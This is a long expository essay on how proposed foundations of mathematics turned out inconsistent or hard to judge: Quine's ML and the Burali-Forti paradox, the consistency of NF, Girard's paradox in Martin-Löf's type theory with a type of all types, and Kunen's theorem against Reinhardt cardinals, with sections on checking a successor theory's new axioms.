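 - If δ is less than α, the principle holds for δ, so the ordinals below δ also have order type δ. They are a proper initial segment of the ordinals below α and match the whole, which is impossible.
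 - If δ is greater than α, the ordinals below some β less than α have order type α. But the principle holds for β, so their order type is β, which is not α.
5. By the counting principle, the ordinals below Ω have order type Ω. So the ordinals match a proper initial segment of themselves, which is impossible.

Line 1 depends on letting conditions about classes define sets. Line 4 depends on there being a class for every condition, because "the principle fails for α" is unstratified and defines no set. Line 4 is not available in NF. Quine built ML to allow unstratified induction, but the rule that gave him a suitable set of natural numbers also gave him a set of ordinals for which the paradox works. Forster notes that the book never discusses ordinal arithmetic, so Quine's own development of the system would not have led him to the contradiction.

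Zach's list credits Rosser alone, but Roger Lyndon, a former student of Quine's, deserves equal credit. Rosser gives the dates in a footnote. In late September he wrote to Quine that he could not convince himself that the system excluded the paradox. Quine was busy and asked him to investigate. Rosser sent a draft of his paper, and on October 24 Quine replied that it undoubtedly established the paradox. Lyndon found the same contradiction in the second half of October while studying ordinals in Quine's system. He assumed he had made a mistake, could not find it, and sent Quine his proof in December. Quine called it painstaking, detailed and correct. Rosser judged the discoveries simultaneous. Lyndon seems never to have published his proof.

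### Wang's repair

Quine published a temporary fix in 1941. The logician Hao Wang found the lasting repair, which Quine adopted in the second edition of 1951. *A formal system of logic* (Wang, 1951) changed only the rule for sets, so conditions about classes still define classes. A condition now defines a set if it is stratified and all its variables, including those governed by "every" and "some", range over sets.

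This stops the derivation at line 1. The order types of class-well-orderings now form a proper class, much as the ordinals do in ZF. The order types of ordinary well-orderings still form a set, as in NF, but their ordering is not a class-well-ordering, so line 4 fails for them.

Wang also proved that the repaired ML is consistent if NF is. The idea is to take any model of NF and count every collection of its objects as a class. Every condition picks out some collection, so the axioms for classes are true. The conditions that define sets no longer mention classes, so they are conditions of NF, and the model already contains the sets they define. The argument fails for the 1940 rule, because a condition about all classes may pick out a collection that is not a set of the model.

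The same construction works with any model of NF, so the repaired ML proves no statement about sets that NF doesn't prove, although Quine had wanted a real increase in strength. Quine's natural numbers still form a class and still obey induction for every condition, but ML no longer proves that they form a set, which Quine needed to build the real numbers as sets. Looking for a better proof that they form a set would not help, because Orey showed in 1964 that induction on the natural numbers for unstratified conditions implies the consistency of NF. By Gödel's theorem, NF cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that logicians now regard ML as a pointless complication of NF and do no research on it.

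Whether the 1940 rule leads to a contradiction depends on the theory it extends. Forster judges it harmless for a weak fragment of NF in which the conditions that define sets use only two levels. But it leads to a contradiction even in NFU, the much weaker variant of NF that allows objects that are not sets.

### Nobody has refuted NF

Mathematicians still sometimes repeat a rumour that NF is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the rumour to misreports of Rosser's result, which concerns only the 1940 version of ML. Rosser's derivation cannot be carried over to NF, because NF has no classes and cannot express "every subclass". Zach describes NF as originating in *Mathematical Logic*, an error that two readers corrected in the comments.

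Another strengthening of NF did fail. The axiom of choice says that for any collection of nonempty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. It implies that every set has a well-ordering. In 1953 Ernst Specker proved in NF that V has no well-ordering, so NF with the axiom of choice is inconsistent. Since every finite set has a well-ordering, his result also shows that V is infinite. NF therefore proves the axiom of infinity, though not for the reason Quine gave in 1937.

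In the same year Rosser published *Logic for Mathematicians*, a textbook that develops ordinary mathematics in NF and discusses and uses the axiom of choice. Specker's result did not invalidate the book because Rosser had adopted only countable choice as an axiom, which allows infinitely many choices only when one can list the sets as a first, a second and so on. When he reviewed Specker's paper, Rosser suggested that a restricted form of choice was enough for the results in his book. Nobody has derived a contradiction from NF with countable choice, and all known failures of choice in NF involve very large sets such as V.

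Holmes writes that Specker's result made mathematicians lose interest in applying the system and raised doubts about whether NF was consistent. Ronald Jensen showed in 1969 that NFU is consistent with the full axiom of choice. One can redo Rosser's mathematics, treating ordered pairs differently, in an extension of NFU that is consistent if ZFC is, but by then nobody was interested in doing so.

### The consistency of NF

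Quine's argument for NF had a gap. In the theory of types, a proof about one type can be repeated one type up, but it does not follow that a sentence is true at one type exactly when it is true at the next. Specker showed that NF is consistent if and only if the theory of types stays consistent when this equivalence is added as an axiom for each sentence. The added axioms are strong, and for decades nobody could prove that the resulting theory was consistent. Consistency is much easier to prove for NFU, and Jensen's proof needs no more than Peano arithmetic.

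Randall Holmes showed in 1995 that NF is consistent if and only if tangled type theory is. From 2010 he tried to write out a proof that tangled type theory has a model, but the drafts were so intricate that each new one was likely to contain new errors. Students at Cambridge began to formalize a version of the proof in 2022, and Sky Wilshaw completed the verification in Lean in April 2024. *New Foundations is consistent* (Wilshaw 2024) describes the result as a proof that NF is consistent relative to ZFC.

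The Lean code constructs a model of tangled type theory, which is the difficult part. The consistency of NF then follows by an older argument of Holmes's. In the version notes to their paper of the same title, Holmes and Wilshaw (2024) record that twelve days after the verification was complete, Holmes noticed that an edit had accidentally deleted a crucial inequality from the text, but this did not affect the Lean proof. Set theorists have begun to treat the question as settled, and *What David Teaches Goliath* (2026) cites the consistency of NF as an established result.

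Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly if ZFC is consistent with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The consistency of NF requires no such cardinals. The AI-generated Lean proof of November 2026 shows that NF and NFU with infinity can interpret each other, which reduces the consistency of NF to that of the theory of types with infinity. Zermelo set theory, which is weaker than ZF, proves the theory of types with infinity consistent, so NF is a fairly weak theory even though it has a set of everything. According to the account that theHigherGeometer quotes, the interpretability result was new and the argument differs from that of Holmes and Wilshaw.

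The 192-state machine that came with this proof halts only if NF is inconsistent, but its small size is not further evidence that NF is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists similar machines for ZF, the smallest known of which went from 7,910 states in May 2016 to 215 in October 2026. ZF's axioms did not change in that time, but programmers, and lately AI models, found shorter ways to write the search.

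### The check

The case of ML suggests checking how a theory's old axioms are affected when its vocabulary grows. Many theories have a rule that gives an axiom for every condition of a certain form. If a successor's language can express more conditions, and its designers let the old rule cover them, the successor gains axioms that nobody wrote down individually. In ML, Quine kept NF's comprehension rule almost word for word but allowed the variables to range over classes.

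So the parent should list every rule in its own theory that applies to all conditions, such as induction in PA, and check whether the successor applies any of them to conditions in the new vocabulary. If not, there may be an easy relative consistency proof like Wang's, which adds the new objects to any model of the old theory. In that case the new objects yield no new theorems in the old language, though they may shorten proofs. If the successor does extend an old rule, confidence in the parent's theory does not carry over, and the extended rule needs its own justification.

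For each known paradox, the parent should also write down the step that its own theory blocks, and ask whether the addition supplies that step. NF blocks Burali-Forti only because it lacks unstratified induction, which Quine wanted classes to provide. The parent has to ask this again for each theory, because an axiom's safety in one is little evidence of its safety in another. Gödel proved that adding the axiom of choice cannot make ZF inconsistent, but the same axiom contradicts NF. If the parent cannot find the step at which a known paradox fails in the successor's theory, it should not accept the successor yet. Rosser could not find that step for Quine's system in September, a few weeks before he proved the system inconsistent.

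## Martin-Löf's type of all types

In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a theory with a type of all types, which was a member of itself, and gave a proof that the theory was consistent. The logician Jean-Yves Girard then derived a contradiction in the theory. The steps of Martin-Löf's proof were valid, but the proof assumed that there is a type of all types.

### Types, terms and proofs

In type theory every object has a type. The notation a : A means that the term a has type A, so 3 : N means that 3 is a natural number. Doubling takes numbers to numbers, so it has type N → N. In a dependent function type, the type of the result depends on the argument. If List(n) is the type of lists of n numbers, the function that takes each n to a list of n zeros has type (Πn : N) List(n).

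Types also serve as propositions, and the members of a proposition are its proofs. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns every proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "every n has property P" is a function that takes each n to a proof of P(n), so its type is (Πn : N) P(n). A machine checks a proof by checking that a term has the right type. A false proposition is a type with no members. Logicians write ⊥ for the standard empty type and define not-A as A → ⊥. The theory is inconsistent if some term has type ⊥ without assumptions, because one can turn a member of ⊥ into a member of any type.

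Terms are also programs. A term is in normal form if no step of computation remains, and a theory is normalizing if every term reaches a normal form. Computation does not change a term's type, and no term in normal form has type ⊥, so a normalizing theory is consistent. *A Machine-checked Proof of Consistency for Impredicative Pure Type Systems* (2026) verifies this inference for a class of type theories, but assumes normalization.

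### The rule and its appeal

Martin-Löf's rule was V : V, where V is the type of all types. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Type Theory* (2006), he reached it by combining three ideas that each looked sound. Russell had held that the things a function applies to always form a type. Higher-order logic quantifies over all propositions, so there should be a type of all propositions. If propositions and types are the same things, the type of all propositions is V, and V must belong to itself because it is a type.

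The resulting theory could express a lot with few rules. Pistone (2017), in *Polymorphism and the obstinate circularity of second order logic*, describes it as needing little more than dependent function types and V. The empty type, for example, needs no rule of its own because it can be defined as (ΠX : V) X, whose members would be functions that produce a member of every type. *Martin-Löf’s Type Theory* notes that the 1971 theory could easily interpret first-order arithmetic, second-order logic and simple type theory. Programming language designers liked the rule for the same reason. Reinhold (1989) wrote that dependent types and a type of all types together give "enormous expressive power at very little apparent cost".

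N. G. de Bruijn, whose AUTOMATH project pioneered writing proofs as typed terms, had been more cautious. He considered a weaker step, letting functions take types as arguments, and remarked, "It is difficult to see what happens if we admit this".

### Why Russell's paradox does not apply directly

Having a type of all types, V, does not let one define the type of all types that are not members of themselves, because "a : A" is not a proposition in type theory. It is a statement about the term a, which the rules for forming terms either support or do not. No type corresponds to it, so one cannot negate it or use it as a condition. The version with predicates also fails, because a predicate on types has type V → V, so it applies to members of V but is not itself a member of V. To imitate Frege's contradiction, one would need to encode each predicate as a type and be able to recover the predicate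 from that type.

One can get around this obstacle by representing sets as other objects. In 2001, Alexandre Miquel showed that Russell's paradox works in a theory with V : V if sets are represented as graphs, with arrows for membership. If the theory also has inductive types, the proof of a contradiction is much shorter. A tree is defined as a type X together with a tree for each member of X, and these trees are called its branches. Since X can be the type of trees itself, there is a tree that has every tree as a branch, including itself. But trees are built up from their branches, so no tree can be a branch of itself. Thierry Coquand describes this contradiction in *Some remarks about Dependent Type Theory*. *Stratified Type Theory* (2023) gives a variant closer to Russell's paradox, using a tree whose branches are the trees that are not branches of themselves.

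### Girard's argument

Girard, who had neither of these shortcuts, adapted the Burali-Forti paradox, which Rosser had used against Quine. The steps below simplify a version in Rocq's library of paradoxes. *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant* (Alonso 2026) explains that version line by line.

An ordering is a type with a transitive relation "below". It is well-founded if induction works for it, meaning that if a property holds of each member x whenever it holds of everything below x, then it holds of every member.

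1. In a well-founded ordering no member is below itself. The proof is by induction. Suppose that nothing below x is below itself. If x were below itself, x would be one of these things, so it would not be below itself. Hence x is not below itself.
2. Let W be the type of all well-founded orderings. Its definition refers to all types, and V : V makes W one of those types.
3. For A and B in W, say that A is less than B if an order-preserving map takes A into the part of B below some member b. This relation is transitive. If f maps A into B below b, and g maps B into C, then g after f maps A into C below g(b).
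4. The relation is also well-founded. Let P be a property that holds of an ordering whenever it holds of all lesser ones. Take any B in W. Induction on b shows that P holds of every ordering A that some f maps into B below b. Any C less than A maps into A below some member a, and f carries it into B below f(a). Since f(a) is below b, the induction hypothesis says that P holds of C. As this is so for every C less than A, P holds of A. So P holds of everything less than B, and therefore of B.
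5. So W, ordered by "less than", is a well-founded ordering. Call it Ω. It is a member of W.
6. Every A in W is less than Ω. To see this, map each member a of A to the part of A below a, which is a well-founded ordering and so belongs to W. If a is below a′, the part below a is less than the part below a′. All these parts are less than A. The map therefore preserves order and takes A into the part of W below A.
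7. Since Ω is a member of W, line 6 makes Ω less than itself. This contradicts line 1.

In ZF the argument fails at line 5, because the well-founded orderings do not form a set.

A theory with only function types cannot define W directly as a type of pairs, each consisting of a type and a relation. It has to encode the pairs as functions, and the argument then needs a way to recover an ordering from its code. The Calculus of Constructions, which Coquand designed in 1984 and 1985, can form the same encoded type of orderings but is consistent, so it cannot allow full recovery. Girard used only the weaker fact that equal codes encode isomorphic orderings, and his proof of this relies on the rule V : V. The fact about equal codes has the same role as the half of Basic Law V that Russell used, by which concepts with the same extension hold of the same things.

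### Shorter contradictions

Coquand published an analysis of Girard's paradox in 1986, but the proof terms were large. Hurkens (1995), in *A simplification of Girard's paradox*, found a much shorter term of type ⊥, which proves and disproves that a certain object is well-founded. A related argument by Coquand, in *A variation of Reynolds-Hurkens Paradox*, needs no orderings. It assumes that a type A has a member for every family of properties of A's members, and that one can recover the family F(x) from the member x.

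1. Let S be the family of all properties p such that, whenever p holds of x, p is not in F(x). Let s be the member for S, so that F(s) = S.
2. Let q be the property that x has when none of the properties of x is in F(x).
3. q is in S. If q holds of x, then q is one of the properties of x, so q is not in F(x).
4. q holds of s. If p is a property of s and p is in F(s), then p is in S, so by the definition of S it is not in F(s). Hence no property of s is in F(s).
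5. By line 4, q is a property of s and therefore not in F(s), which is S. This contradicts line 3.

One can run the resulting proof of ⊥ as a program. No term of type ⊥ has a normal form, so the program never terminates. Coquand shows that under a suitable order of computation it returns to its starting point after two steps, and then repeats forever. Other versions of the proof never repeat exactly. When he ran the version from his 1986 analysis, the term grew more and more complicated.

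Programmers can use such terms to write programs that loop, which need not be a defect in a programming language. It is a defect in a proof checker, even apart from the contradiction, because checking a term's type may require deciding whether two types compute to the same result, and with V : V some of these computations never end. Reinhold argued that no algorithm can check types in such a language.

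### System U and System U⁻

Girard found his contradiction in a theory he called System U, which does not include V : V. System U extends System Fω (F-omega), which is consistent. In Fω, terms have types, and types have kinds. The kind of all types is ∗, and ∗ → ∗ is the kind of operators that turn one type into another, as "list of" turns "number" into "list of numbers". If one reads types as propositions, kinds are the domains that propositions quantify over, and Fω amounts to a higher-order logic.

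*Y is not typable in λU and neither are Θ, Ω* (Geuvers, 2025) lists the rules of System U, which permit two further kinds of expression. System U⁻ (U-minus) has only one of them.

| What one can form | Fω | U⁻ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function types between types | yes | yes | yes |
| Types that quantify over the members of a kind | yes | yes | yes |
| Function kinds, such as ∗ → ∗ | yes | yes | yes |
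| Kinds that quantify over all kinds | no | yes | yes |
| Types that quantify over all kinds | no | no | yes |

We can easily show that Fω is consistent by interpreting each type as one of two truth values. Then ∗ has two members, ∗ → ∗ has four, and every other kind is also finite, so a truth table determines whether a quantified type is true. Every type that has a term without assumptions is true, while ⊥, which is true only if all types are true, is false. A kind that can quantify over all kinds no longer has a finite table.

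Such kinds are not contradictory by themselves. The rules for function kinds and for quantifying over all kinds form a copy of System F, a smaller theory that Girard had proved normalizing. But with both features one can define the following kind:

A = (Πk)((((k → ∗) → ∗) → k) → k)

Here k ranges over all kinds, including A. A member of k → ∗ is a property of members of k, and a member of (k → ∗) → ∗ is a family of such properties. A therefore comes close to having a member for every family of its own properties, as the five-line argument requires. One can't recover the family exactly, but a weaker equation holds, and Coquand shows that a slightly longer version of the argument needs only this equation. Building A requires quantification over all kinds, while stating the properties and deriving the contradiction from them requires higher-order logic.

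In 1983 John Reynolds conjectured that System F has a model in which types are ordinary sets and function types contain all functions between them. A year later he proved that it has no such model, so the consistency of System F depends on interpreting its types in some other way. The proof was an early warning about adding higher-order logic to System F, because doing so brings back something like power sets, which are incompatible with the system.

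Girard proved in 1972 that System U is inconsistent, and wrote that U⁻ was "maybe consistent". Coquand proved U⁻ inconsistent in a 1991 talk, published in 1994. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Girard with the result for U⁻, but Geuvers and Coquand both say he left the question open. Coquand recalls that he noticed that his derivation worked in U⁻ only when he wrote it in a newer notation that lists the quantification rules separately, where he could see that he had never let a type quantify over all kinds.

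Proofs in System U can still be checked despite the contradiction. Geuvers states that everything in the system except proofs still has a normal form, and that type checking is decidable. A correct checker would always stop and determine whether a text is a proof, even though every proposition in the system is provable.

### The normalization proof

Martin-Löf's unpublished 1971 paper contained a proof that every term of his theory has a normal form. Coquand calls this proof formally correct, while Pistone calls it wrong, but they agree on what happened. Each step follows, but the metatheory in which Martin-Löf carried out the proof was itself inconsistent.

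The method, due to William Tait and Girard, is to define which terms of each type are "computable", so that computable terms always have normal forms, and then to show that every term is computable. A function is computable if it takes computable arguments to computable values. Computability is harder to define for a type that quantifies over all types, because those types include the type itself. Girard solved this for System F by quantifying over candidates, which are sets of terms that could be the computable terms of some type. Every candidate is a subset of the set of all terms, so ZF proves that the set of all candidates exists.

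In Pistone's reconstruction of the argument for V, a candidate is a pair of a set and a relation between terms and members of that set. A computable member of V is a type together with a candidate for it. By the rule V : V, the type V must also have a candidate, whose set must be the set of all candidates. This set would contain a pair that has the set itself as a component. ZF has no such set, but a theory with a type of all types does, and according to Coquand, Martin-Löf used such a theory as his metatheory.

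Frege had argued in *Grundgesetze* that every expression in his system refers to something, which would have made the system consistent. Pistone points out that Martin-Löf's proof, unlike Frege's argument, had no circular definition for a reader to find. A metatheory can also resemble the theory it is about without being suspect. Girard's proof for System F justifies quantification over all types by a comprehension axiom of much the same strength, and Coquand argues that the most elegant normalization proofs keep the two theories as close as possible. But Girard's proof also works in ZF, which people trust for other reasons. Pistone conjectures that the 1971 theory can prove its own normalization with a proof like Martin-Löf's, without first deriving a contradiction. If so, someone who accepted V : V could have checked the whole proof inside the theory and found nothing wrong.

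### Universes

Martin-Löf replaced V with a sequence of universes U₀, U₁, U₂, …, where each is a member of the next and none is a member of itself. A type that quantifies over all types in U₀ belongs to U₁. The type of well-founded orderings on types in U₀ therefore belongs to U₁, and so does the type underlying Ω. Lines 1 to 4 of Girard's argument still hold, but Ω is not an ordering on a type in U₀, so it is not a member of W and line 5 fails. The change had a considerable drawback. *Martin-Löf’s Type Theory* notes that his later theories, unlike the 1971 theory, cannot interpret second-order logic or simple type theory.

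Coquand kept quantification over all propositions but stopped identifying propositions with types. In the Calculus of Constructions, Prop is a type whose members are propositions, and a proposition may quantify over anything, including all of Prop. Prop belongs to a larger collection, Type. One can add a hierarchy of universes above Prop as long as each satisfies Martin-Löf's restriction. Allowing Prop's unrestricted quantification at two levels, one above the other, would reproduce the inconsistent System U⁻. Miquel proved that the system with Prop and two further universes is consistent if and only if Zermelo set theory is.

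Rocq combines Prop with a hierarchy of this kind, and Lean has a similar design. When a user writes "Type" without choosing a level, Rocq gives each occurrence an unknown level, collects the conditions that the levels must meet, and rejects a definition if no choice of levels meets them all. The library file that Alonso explains tests this on the Burali-Forti paradox. It proves ⊥ from the assumption that some type encodes all relations on all types, and then defines the obvious candidate, the type of pairs of a type and a relation on it. This type of pairs must have a higher level than the types in the pairs. But forming Ω requires putting the type of pairs itself into a pair, so its level must also be no higher than theirs. No choice of levels meets both conditions, so Rocq reports a "Universe Inconsistency" without detecting the paradox itself.

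Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.Hurkens* uses Hurkens's argument to prove that Type differs from every smaller type. Rocq can also run with universe checking off, and *Stratified Type Theory* gives code for Hurkens's paradox in that mode. A report that a proof assistant has accepted a proof is therefore incomplete unless it states the settings used.

### The check

If a successor comes with a consistency proof, anyone judging it should find out which theory the proof is written in and check that every collection the proof mentions exists in a theory they already trust. Martin-Löf's proof uses the set of all candidates, which does not exist in ZF. If the proof needs a stronger metatheory, they should compare that theory's extra axioms with the ones the successor adds. If both make the same assumption in different words, the proof gives no reason to believe that assumption.

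The parent should also require a consistency proof that covers all the successor's rules together. System U⁻ shows that proving each feature consistent separately is not enough, because a model that shows one feature is consistent may be incompatible with another. If there is no joint proof, it helps to list the rules, as in the table above, find the smallest combination that nobody has proved consistent, and try the known paradoxes there first.

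A more mechanical test for a successor based on type theory is to write a level next to every mention of "all types". Anything that quantifies over the types of one level should belong to a higher level, with at most one exception at the bottom, such as Prop. If no assignment of levels works, the parent should try to carry out Girard's argument in the theory. Even if an assignment works, the parent should rerun the successor's proofs with universe checking switched on.

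## Reinhardt cardinals and Kunen's theorem

In his 1967 dissertation, the logician William Reinhardt proposed studying set theory with a very strong new axiom, that the universe of sets has a non-trivial elementary embedding into itself. Kenneth Kunen soon proved that the axiom contradicts ZFC. His proof uses the axiom of choice, and there is still no accepted proof that Reinhardt's axiom contradicts ZF.

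### The ladder of large cardinals

ZF builds its sets in stages, one for each ordinal. V(0) is empty, V(α+1) contains every subset of V(α), and a limit stage such as V(ω) collects everything from the earlier stages. Every set appears at some stage. V alone stands for the universe of all sets, which in ZF is not itself a set. A cardinal is an ordinal that has no one-to-one correspondence with any smaller ordinal, so ω is a cardinal and ω + 1 is not.

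A large cardinal axiom states that there is a cardinal with some property that makes it too large for ZFC to prove it exists. Strongly inaccessible cardinals are among the smallest of these. An uncountable cardinal κ is strongly inaccessible if every smaller ordinal has fewer than κ subsets and κ is not the limit of fewer than κ smaller ordinals. V(κ) then satisfies every axiom of ZFC, so ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal proves Con(ZFC). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if this stronger theory is consistent, ZFC therefore cannot prove that it is, even with Con(ZFC) as an added assumption.

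Axioms higher in the large cardinal hierarchy prove the consistency of those below them. Osinski (2026) explains in *Compactness beyond choice and HOD* that set theorists use this hierarchy to measure the strength of other theories.

### Elementary embeddings and critical points

An elementary embedding of a structure M into a structure N is a function j such that any first-order statement about objects in M holds in M exactly when the same statement about their images under j holds in N. Doubling is an elementary embedding of the rational numbers, with their order, into themselves. Adding 1 is not an elementary embedding of the natural numbers, with their order, into themselves, because "nothing is less than x" is true of 0 but false of its image, 1.

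An elementary embedding j of V fixes every set that a formula can single out. The empty set is the only set without members, so j sends it to itself, and likewise for 1, 2, 3 and ω. If j is non-trivial, meaning that it moves some set, then it also moves some ordinal. The least such ordinal is its critical point, κ. Since j preserves order, it never sends an ordinal to a smaller one, by the argument that showed no well-ordering matches a proper initial segment of itself. So j(κ) is greater than κ.

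Critical points are very large. Suppose that some α below κ had at least κ subsets. Then some function g would map the subsets of α onto the ordinals below κ, and by elementarity j(g) would map them onto the ordinals below j(κ), which include κ. But j fixes every member of α and hence every subset A of α, so j(g) sends A to j(g(A)), which is g(A), an ordinal below κ. So j(g) never takes the value κ, a contradiction. A similar argument shows that κ is not the limit of fewer than κ smaller ordinals, so κ is strongly inaccessible.

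Most of the higher axioms assert that there is an elementary embedding j of V into some class M, and they get stronger as M gets closer to V. *Kunen inconsistency* gives the main steps. For strong cardinals, M contains a specified stage V(θ). For supercompact cardinals, M contains every sequence of its own members up to a specified length, and for huge cardinals that length is j(κ), where κ is the critical point of j. Reinhardt's axiom is the natural limit of this series, where M is V, and set theorists call the critical point of such an embedding a Reinhardt cardinal.

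Later accounts credit Reinhardt with suggesting the axiom and proposing to study its models, but they do not describe him as claiming that it was true.

Since j acts on the whole universe, it is not a set, so the theory needs a new symbol for it. The theory then allows this symbol in the conditions used in two of ZFC's rules. Under the first, a limited form of comprehension, the members of a given set that meet a condition form a set. Under the second, replacement, if a condition assigns one set to each member of a given set, the assigned sets also form a set. Quine had likewise extended an old rule to a new vocabulary.

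### Kunen's proof

The critical sequence is defined by κ₀ = κ and κₙ₊₁ = j(κₙ). By replacement, its terms form a set, so they have a limit, λ. Each κₙ is a cardinal, and so is λ. The embedding takes the sequence κ₀, κ₁, κ₂, … to κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, which has the same limit, so j(λ) = λ.

In the proof, "sequence" means an infinite increasing sequence of ordinals below λ. The first part constructs a function f that assigns an ordinal below λ to every sequence. For any subset of λ of size λ, f takes every value below λ on the sequences drawn from that subset. McCallum (2026), in *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF*, reproduces this version of the proof from Akihiro Kanamori's textbook *The Higher Infinite*.

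1. Call two sequences equivalent if they have the same terms from some point on. Choose one representative from each class of equivalent sequences.
2. If a sequence x is what remains of a representative after one removes its first few terms (at least one), let g(x) be the last term removed. Otherwise let g(x) be 0. For example, if 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, … is a representative, then g takes the value 5 on 7, 11, ….
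3. There is a set A of λ ordinals below λ such that g takes every value in A on the sequences from any subset of A of size λ. Suppose there were no such A. Then every set of size λ would have a member a and a subset of size λ on whose sequences g never takes the value a. Starting from λ itself, this gives a member a₁ and a subset A₁. Discard everything in A₁ up to a₁ and repeat, to get a₂ and A₂, then a₃ and A₃, and so on. So g never takes the value aₙ on a sequence from Aₙ, and all the later terms aₙ₊₁, aₙ₊₂, … belong to Aₙ.
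4. The sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … is equivalent to some representative, so the two agree from some term aₘ on. Removing the representative's terms up to and including aₘ leaves aₘ₊₁, aₘ₊₂, …, so g takes the value aₘ on this sequence. But it is a sequence from Aₘ, which contradicts line 3.
5. Renumber the members of A, in order, as the ordinals below λ, and replace any value of g outside A by 0. This turns g into the required f.

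The second part applies the embedding to f.

6. Since j(λ) = λ, elementarity gives j(f) the same property as f. It takes every value below λ on the sequences from any subset of λ of size λ.
7. Let J be the set of all j(α) for α below λ. It is a subset of λ, and it has size λ because j is one-to-one. So there is a sequence s from J on which j(f) takes the value κ.
8. The terms of s are j(t₀), j(t₁), j(t₂), … for some sequence t. Since j fixes every natural number, the terms of j(t) are also j(t₀), j(t₁), j(t₂), …, so j(t) = s.
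9. By elementarity, the value of j(f) at j(t) is j(f(t)). So κ = j(f(t)), which means that κ is in the range of j.
10. But j fixes every ordinal below κ, and it sends κ and everything above it to ordinals greater than κ. So κ is not in the range of j. This is a contradiction.

Line 1 uses the axiom of choice, because no rule selects a representative from each class. Line 3 uses a weak form of it to make infinitely many selections one after another. Lines 6 to 10 work in ZF. Without choice, the argument therefore proves that if V has such an embedding, no function like f exists for its λ.

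The proof also needs replacement for conditions that mention j, since otherwise the critical sequence might be unbounded in the ordinals and so have no limit. A theory that extends only comprehension to such conditions is consistent if I3, one of the axioms just below Kunen's bound, is consistent with ZFC. The check from Quine's case would have identified the extended replacement rule, but it would not have produced the contradiction.

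Frege, Quine and Martin-Löf each built a faulty principle into a system intended for use. Reinhardt's axiom, by contrast, was a hypothesis added to ZFC, and no accepted theory depended on it. Kunen's result required no change to ZFC, and it also established a fact about all the weaker embedding axioms. Whenever j embeds V into a class M, the set J is missing from M.

### The axioms just below the bound

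The proof only needs j to act on part of the universe. A sequence is a subset of V(λ), so it belongs to V(λ+1). One can code f as a set of members of V(λ+1), so f belongs to V(λ+2). ZFC therefore proves that there is no non-trivial elementary embedding of V(λ+2) into itself. Set theorists have studied four axioms slightly weaker than the existence of such an embedding, and several stronger hypotheses in set theory without choice.

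| Hypothesis | What j embeds | With choice | Without choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | V(λ) into itself | no contradiction known | no contradiction known |
| I2 | V into a class that contains all of V(λ) | no contradiction known | no contradiction known |
| I1 | V(λ+1) into itself | no contradiction known | no contradiction known |
| I0 | L(V(λ+1)) into itself | no contradiction known | no contradiction known |
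| Kunen's case | V(λ+2) into itself | inconsistent | consistent if ZFC + I0 is |
| The next stage | V(λ+3) into itself | inconsistent | McCallum announces a refutation |
| Reinhardt's axiom | V into itself | inconsistent | McCallum announces a refutation |

L(V(λ+1)) is the smallest model of ZF that contains V(λ+1) and all the ordinals. I0 requires the critical point of j to be below λ. If I0 and choice both hold, V contains a function f of the kind Kunen used, but L(V(λ+1)) does not. If it did, one could apply j to f and refute I0 by lines 6 to 10. This refutation is blocked only because j acts on a model in which choice fails.

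If I3 is consistent, so is the theory without replacement for j. I3 gives an embedding j of V(λ) into itself, and V(λ) with this j is a model of the theory. V(λ) satisfies ZFC, and comprehension holds even for conditions that mention j, because V(λ) contains all subsets of its members. Replacement fails for such conditions because the critical sequence has no upper bound in V(λ).

### Giving up the axiom of choice

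The referee of Kunen's paper asked whether the theorem could be proved without the axiom of choice. *Even ordinals and the Kunen inconsistency* (Goldberg, 2021) described the question as unanswered. Meanwhile, set theorists had studied axioms much stronger than Reinhardt's. According to *Large cardinals beyond choice* (Bagaria, Koellner and Woodin, 2019), Reinhardt cardinals are only the beginning of a hierarchy of large cardinals that contradict choice, and this hierarchy appears to be highly ordered.

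Berkeley cardinals are much higher up. A cardinal δ is Berkeley if, for every transitive set M that contains δ and every ordinal α below δ, there is a non-trivial elementary embedding of M into itself whose critical point is between α and δ. (A set is transitive if it contains all the members of its members.) Osinski recounts that Hugh Woodin introduced these cardinals over 30 years ago to explore axioms that might be inconsistent with ZF, and that no inconsistency has been found. Osinski also proved that a Berkeley cardinal exists exactly when first-order logic has a compactness property that lets one combine models of the parts of a theory into a model of the whole. Such connections make the axiom less arbitrary, but they do not show that it is consistent, since an inconsistent axiom is also equivalent to many interesting statements.

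Reinhardt cardinals would make the axiom of choice fail badly. Schlutzenberg (2020), in *Reinhardt cardinals and non-definability*, showed that if one exists, there is no set X such that every set is definable from ordinals, X and members of X.

The best evidence concerns the lowest of these hypotheses. In another paper, Schlutzenberg proved that ZF with a non-trivial elementary embedding of V(λ+2) into itself is consistent if ZFC + I0 is. He started from an I0 embedding and found a smaller model of ZF in which part of that embedding takes V(λ+2) to itself. That model has to omit Kunen's function f, so choice fails in it. Osinski notes that the converse also holds, so each theory is consistent if and only if the other is.

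Someone who trusts ZFC + I0 has a reason to accept an embedding of V(λ+2) into itself, but that reason does not extend to V(λ+3). Goldberg showed that an embedding of V(λ+3) into itself, together with a weak form of choice, implies the consistency of ZFC + I0. An embedding of V(λ+2) cannot imply this, because ZF with such an embedding would then prove its own consistency.

Several researchers have tried to refute the higher axioms in ZF and obtained only partial results. This is some evidence that the axioms are consistent, but it is weaker than a similar record in ZFC would be. It is very hard to prove anything about infinite sets without the axiom of choice, so researchers could miss a contradiction because they lack the tools to find it. Goldberg judged that there was "scant evidence" for the consistency of any axiom beyond Kunen's bound.

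### McCallum's announced refutation

In a January 2026 preprint, McCallum claims to refute in ZF every hypothesis from V(λ+3) upward. The argument applies even to embeddings that preserve only statements that begin with "there is an x such that" and otherwise quantify only over the members of given sets. If the proof is right, almost the whole hierarchy without choice is inconsistent, including Reinhardt and Berkeley cardinals, and only the V(λ+2) case remains unrefuted.

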